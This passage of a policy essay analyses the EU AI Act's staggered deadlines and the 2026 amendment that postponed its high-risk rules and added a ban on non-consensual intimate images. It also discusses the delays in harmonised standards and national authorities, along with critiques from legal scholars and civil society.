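Most of the delay came before that. In November 2025 the Commission had the consultation responses and a bill that could have included the ban, but it left the ban out. Bertuzzi reported in March 2026 that the Commission had told Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The yearly check was supposed to warn the legislators, but the Commission formally reported the gap almost two weeks after the negotiators had agreed how to close it.

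A faster procedure would therefore not have helped much by itself. If the Commission had been able to change the bans by delegated act, and had spent three months preparing one after the consultation closed in July 2025, the change could have taken effect between January and April 2026. But the Commission would first have had to decide that a ban was needed, and its November proposal suggests it had not.

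The timing was also lucky, because a suitable bill was already under negotiation. If the Commission had proposed a separate ban on the day it published its review, and the legislators had worked as fast as they did on the 2026 amendment, the ban would have applied from about June 2027. At the pace of Cabral's cybersecurity example, with the same time for companies to comply, it would have applied from around April 2028. Cabral worried that an amendment would reopen the whole Act to negotiation, but here that openness allowed Parliament and the Council to add the ban.

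The case is weaker evidence of how quickly the EU could deal with a disputed risk. Few politicians would defend an app that generates nude images of people without their consent, so the negotiators could argue about the wording rather than the aim. A proposal to classify AI companions or tenant screening as high-risk would face reasonable objections, and the negotiations might well resemble those over general-purpose models in 2023.

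The legislators wrote the new ban to need fewer updates. According to the amendment's recitals, safeguards for image generators must be in line with the state of the art. They might include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its output. As better methods appear, providers will have to adopt them even if the law doesn't change. But a provider can't know in advance exactly which safeguards will satisfy the authorities, particularly if it releases its model openly and has no control over what users do with it.

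## Why were the Act's deadlines staggered and then postponed?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but none of its duties applied that day. Article 113 of the *EU AI Act* spread their start dates over the next three years. The drafters explained most of these dates in a note reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 179*. The 2026 amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems and left most of the others unchanged.

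| Rules | Original start | Start since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for the new ban on intimate images |
| National authorities, approval of testing bodies, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties and most other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with four extra months for some existing systems |
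| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Why the dates differed

The bans came first because the drafters considered the risk from those uses unacceptable. For the first six months, no authority could fine anyone for breaking them, because the rules on penalties started only in August 2025. The drafters still expected the bans to affect other proceedings, such as civil cases. For example, an employee whose employer used a camera to read her moods could cite the ban in court.

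The next date, August 2025, was partly for preparation. Governments had to choose the authorities that would enforce the Act, and those authorities had to approve the independent bodies that check certain high-risk systems. The drafters wanted all this in place a year before companies needed it.

The drafters chose the same date for general-purpose models, but their reason was "the rapid pace of technological advancements and adoption" of these models. They started a year earlier than with recruitment software because of the same rapid change that people who call regulation premature cite as a reason to wait.

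They gave no reason in that note for letting AI in regulated products wait until 2027. Presumably the makers of lifts and medical devices needed longer because they have to comply with both the AI Act and existing product laws, and often have to pass an outside check. The 2026 amendment shortens the gap between the two groups' deadlines from twelve months to eight.

### Systems already on the market

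Article 111 covers systems and models that were already on sale when the rules started. Its treatment of them varies a lot:

- General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the news service EUbusiness notes.
- Systems that generate text, images, sound or video, and were on the market before 2 August 2026, had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.
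- High-risk systems on the market before the high-risk rules start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design.
- High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

An old language model eventually has to meet the Act's requirements, but an old program for ranking job applicants may never have to. There is a decent argument for exempting existing products, because their makers designed them before the rules applied and customers may depend on them. The Act's bans apply to old systems as well as new ones.

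The European Parliament and Council made this exemption more valuable in 2026. They explained that it covers a whole "type and model" of system, so a company that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can go on selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk requirements. They also moved the deadline to match the new start date. A firm that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the first sale.

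The postponement thus leaves applicants without the Act's safeguards for another 16 months and lets companies put more software on the market that may stay outside the rules for good. These effects match the two drawbacks of delay in the worked example about waiting, harm in the meantime and entrenchment.

The exemption matters most for products that providers rarely update. Of the three CV-screening tools discussed earlier, the statistical score could stay the same for a decade, but the agent probably will not, because the supplier will replace the underlying language model. A new model can change how the tool ranks people, so replacing it would probably count as a significant change, although a provider might well dispute that. The exemption therefore favours the oldest and simplest software, which is not necessarily the safest, because a formula with weights taken from past hiring can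 repeat past discrimination indefinitely.

### The late standards

Harmonised standards were supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into something engineers could follow. According to an October 2026 EPRS update, the Commission requested the standards from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

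The Commission had asked for the standards a month before Parliament adopted its position on the Act. This gave the committees more time, but they had to start work on requirements that legislators were still changing. They also had a lot to cover, as the Commission lists ten topics for the standards, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop, document and monitor its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and announced its publication at the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission's decision listing the standard took effect on 14 October.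 Companies could not rely on it for a legal presumption of compliance until then, about three years and five months after the original request.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard one of the first building blocks, but exaggerates in claiming that it "changes everything." The maker of a recruitment tool can use the standard to organise its work and show that it has procedures for checking data. To learn in detail how engineers expect it to test the data, it has to wait for the other standards, which were still in development in late October.

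Outsiders have had trouble following this work. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the organisations develop these standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Openness matters here because companies send many of the engineers who write technical standards. If a law can't start without standards, the industry it regulates has some influence over the starting date, though that doesn't mean anyone deliberately slowed the work.

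### The late governments

Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing their national authorities, according to Hanane Taidi, the head of TIC Council (Euronews, 2025). Until they chose them, the system for approving testing bodies could not fully work. TIC Council represents testing companies, which had been hoping for this business, so it had a reason to complain, but the legislators later gave the same problem as a reason for postponing the Act's deadlines.

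Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act's negotiation for Parliament's rapporteur Brando Benifei, thought the lack of enforcement authorities was a bigger problem than the lack of standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli pointed out that the law can apply without standards, because they are voluntary and a company can show compliance in other ways, but it can't work without authorities to enforce it. Blaming the standards organisations was convenient for governments that had not done their own part.

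She is right about the law, but in practice a small company without a standard has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means, probably with a lawyer's help, and may have to repeat the work when the standard appears. A large company can more easily afford this. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems might have helped, but it missed the deadline for those too.

### The letter of July 2025

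On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, whose rules were due to start 30 days later. They complained that EU rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. The pause would give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the law.

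The executives who signed the June 2023 letter, including Mistral's founders, wanted a general law because so little was known about the risks. In 2025 the executives asked in part for more clarity, which usually means more detail. The two requests can conflict, because it is harder for a company to predict what it will have to do in two years under a short law that an expert body keeps adapting.

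A Commission spokesman refused the next day, saying there would be no pause and no grace period. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. Mistral signed the code of practice that summer despite having signed the letter.

On 19 November 2025, less than five months after refusing to postpone the high-risk rules, the Commission proposed to do so. It had a better reason than in July, because the August deadlines for the standards and the national authorities had passed. It had also come under pressure from industry and from governments worried about European competitiveness, and it is hard to tell from outside the Commission whether the deadlines or the pressure mattered more.

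### Fixed dates or movable ones?

The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start six months (for Annex III systems) or twelve months (for AI in products) after it confirmed that standards or other support were available. If it never confirmed this, the rules would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

Linking the start of the duties to the readiness of standards was sensible in one respect, since it would have timed the duties to the tools for meeting them. But a company planning a product in early 2026 could not have known whether the rules would apply in a year or in nearly two. The link would also have given anyone who wanted a later start a reason to want the standards delayed.

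Parliament and the Council both wanted a delay but preferred certainty about its length to flexibility, so they rejected the movable start and kept only the Commission's final dates. The presidency had worked through at least three compromise drafts, according to a Council of the EU document, before the governments settled their position in March 2026. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March (European Parliament, 2026).

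Observers expected a deal in late April, but the negotiators disagreed over Annex I, the list of product laws (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They had to decide how far the AI Act, rather than product law, should govern AI in products such as machines. They reached an agreement on 7 May (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*). The final law moves machinery largely out of the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

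### Six days to spare

Secondary sources disagree about when the EU adopted the amendment. EPRS, for instance, gives 29 May 2026. In the official text, the European Parliament and Council record the following steps:

| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its position | 16 June |
| Council approves it | 29 June |
| Presidents of both institutions sign | 8 July |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 24 July |
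| Entry into force | 27 July |
| High-risk rules would otherwise have started | 2 August |

The legislators had the amendment take effect on the third day after publication "as a matter of urgency". The AI Act had entered into force on the twentieth day after its publication. If the amendment had followed the same schedule, it would have taken effect on 13 August, and the rules for Annex III would have applied for eleven days with no harmonised standard in legal effect.

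Caroli had warned about this in November. The Commission could have proposed a separate law that changed only the dates, which she thought Parliament and the Council might have passed within a couple of months. By putting the delay into a longer bill, the Commission made it depend on agreement about machinery and everything else in the bill. Companies did not know in the first half of 2026 whether to prepare for the August deadline. Those that prepared on time paid for it earlier than they had to, which gave an advantage to competitors that waited.

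The longer bill did at least leave room for the ban on intimate images.

### What does the delay prove?

The EU wrote detailed rules for high-risk AI, then postponed them a few days before most were due to apply because it decided that nobody was ready. Someone who thought in 2021 that the EU was regulating too early could take the postponement as an admission that they were right.

But "nobody was ready" can mean that people still did not understand the technology well enough to say what the rules should be, which is the prematurity argument. It can also mean that the tools for following and enforcing the rules did not exist yet. The legislators gave only the second reason. In recitals 2 and 40 of the amendment, they blamed the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities, and warned that these delays would make compliance cost more than expected. They mentioned technological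 developments in recital 10, but as a reason for adding the ban on intimate images.

Legislators postponed the rules for recruitment software, credit scoring and exam marking, but not those for general-purpose models, which are the newest technology in the Act and the hardest to predict. The main dangers of the postponed uses had been known since before the Commission's proposal. Legislators don't always state their real reasons, but this choice suggests that they didn't postpone the rules because they knew too little about the technology.

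The start in August 2025 is weak evidence for this, since the companies asked for their pause only a month before, and Parliament and the Council could hardly have changed the law in time. The amendment is better evidence, because in the first half of 2026 the legislators could have changed any part of the Act, yet they didn't postpone the Commission's powers to fine model providers. Those powers started on 2 August 2026, together with national enforcement and the transparency rules (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026)).

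Model providers also had to manage without standards. EPRS notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It points providers instead to the code of practice, which doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that standards would. If a law were impossible to apply without standards, these rules could not have been applied either.

One explanation is that the two groups differ in size. The Commission can discuss a code with a few dozen well-funded model developers, but not with every firm that sells software to schools, banks and employers. A less flattering possibility is that politicians gave relief to the people they hear from most. Many of the largest model developers are American, while the high-risk rules affect companies and public bodies all over Europe, whose governments sit in the Council. Neither explanation depends on how well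 people understand the technology.

### Could the standards be late because AI is hard to understand?

A defender of the prematurity argument can still reasonably reply that the standards may be late because engineers don't know how to measure bias or accuracy in systems that keep changing. If so, the legislators left this problem to committees that could not solve it either.

The order in which the standards have appeared partly fits this explanation. The first one finished covers company procedures, which depend less on the software than a test of accuracy does. A committee can describe how a firm should keep records without agreeing on how to test a language model. But this standard may also have come first because the committee had more to build on, since industry has had general standards for quality management for decades.

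The reply does not work for the national authorities, because a government can decide which ministry or agency will enforce a law without understanding neural networks. Most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, don't need an outside testing body either. Without a national authority, nobody could enforce the rules against a maker of recruitment software, but the company could still follow them.

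The delay is fairly good evidence that the EU set an unrealistic timetable, but weak evidence that it chose its high-risk uses too early. None of the reasons for postponing the rules was a reason to take recruitment or credit scoring off the high-risk list.

### Did the extra time solve anything?

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's problems lie in its design and that postponing the deadlines leaves them mostly unsolved. "The Omnibus gives everyone more time to remain uncertain," she writes. A provider that couldn't comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives.

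Raposo gives several examples. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as health care and policing, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Few testing bodies are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once, and a simpler procedure won't help if nobody can carry it out. Regulatory sandboxes protect participants from fines if they follow the agreed plan, but not from liability if they harm someone. The amendment added an EU-level sandbox that gives smaller firms priority, but she doubts many companies will see enough benefit in joining.

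Raposo's strongest point is about standards, because more time alone will not make one document suitable for both a hospital and a police force. She is less convincing about the threshold for the most capable models. She objects that only a few leading developers can confidently tell whether they have passed 10²⁵ operations, but few other companies come close to that figure, so few others need to know.

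Raposo also calls the changes more cosmetic than real, which underrates some of them. A lift manufacturer, for example, will notice the narrower definition of a safety component and any cut in duplicate duties. Raposo does praise the ban on intimate images as an example of legislators finding and fixing a specific problem.

Defenders of the delay make the more limited claim that it only has to last until the standards, guidelines and authorities are in place, even if the rules themselves don't improve. The legislators argued in the amendment that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much and led countries to interpret the rules differently. A rule that 27 authorities each apply differently, or that some countries can't apply at all, does little for the single market or for applicants.

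By that measure the delay has achieved a little so far. One standard took legal effect within three months of the amendment. Its slow progress is a poor guide to when the rest will be ready, because the other committees don't have to wait for each other. If the rest are late again, the Commission can write common specifications to replace them, an option it could have considered before it asked for a delay.

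Civil society groups also criticised the amendment, but for nearly the opposite reason to Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much. "The AI Omnibus should not have happened," several European organisations wrote in a joint analysis (AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*). They thought the Commission should have provided guidance, money and timely standards, and they saw the talk of simplification as cover for deregulation. They also worried about the precedent set when legislators spent years agreeing on safeguards and then reopened the law before some of the most important ones had applied.

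Companies now have some reason to expect that a deadline will move if enough of the preparation is late. The legislators tried to counter this expectation by telling the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time" to avoid further delays. They did not make the new dates depend on those measures, so the rules for Annex III will start on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless Parliament and the Council change the law again. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were already urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement.
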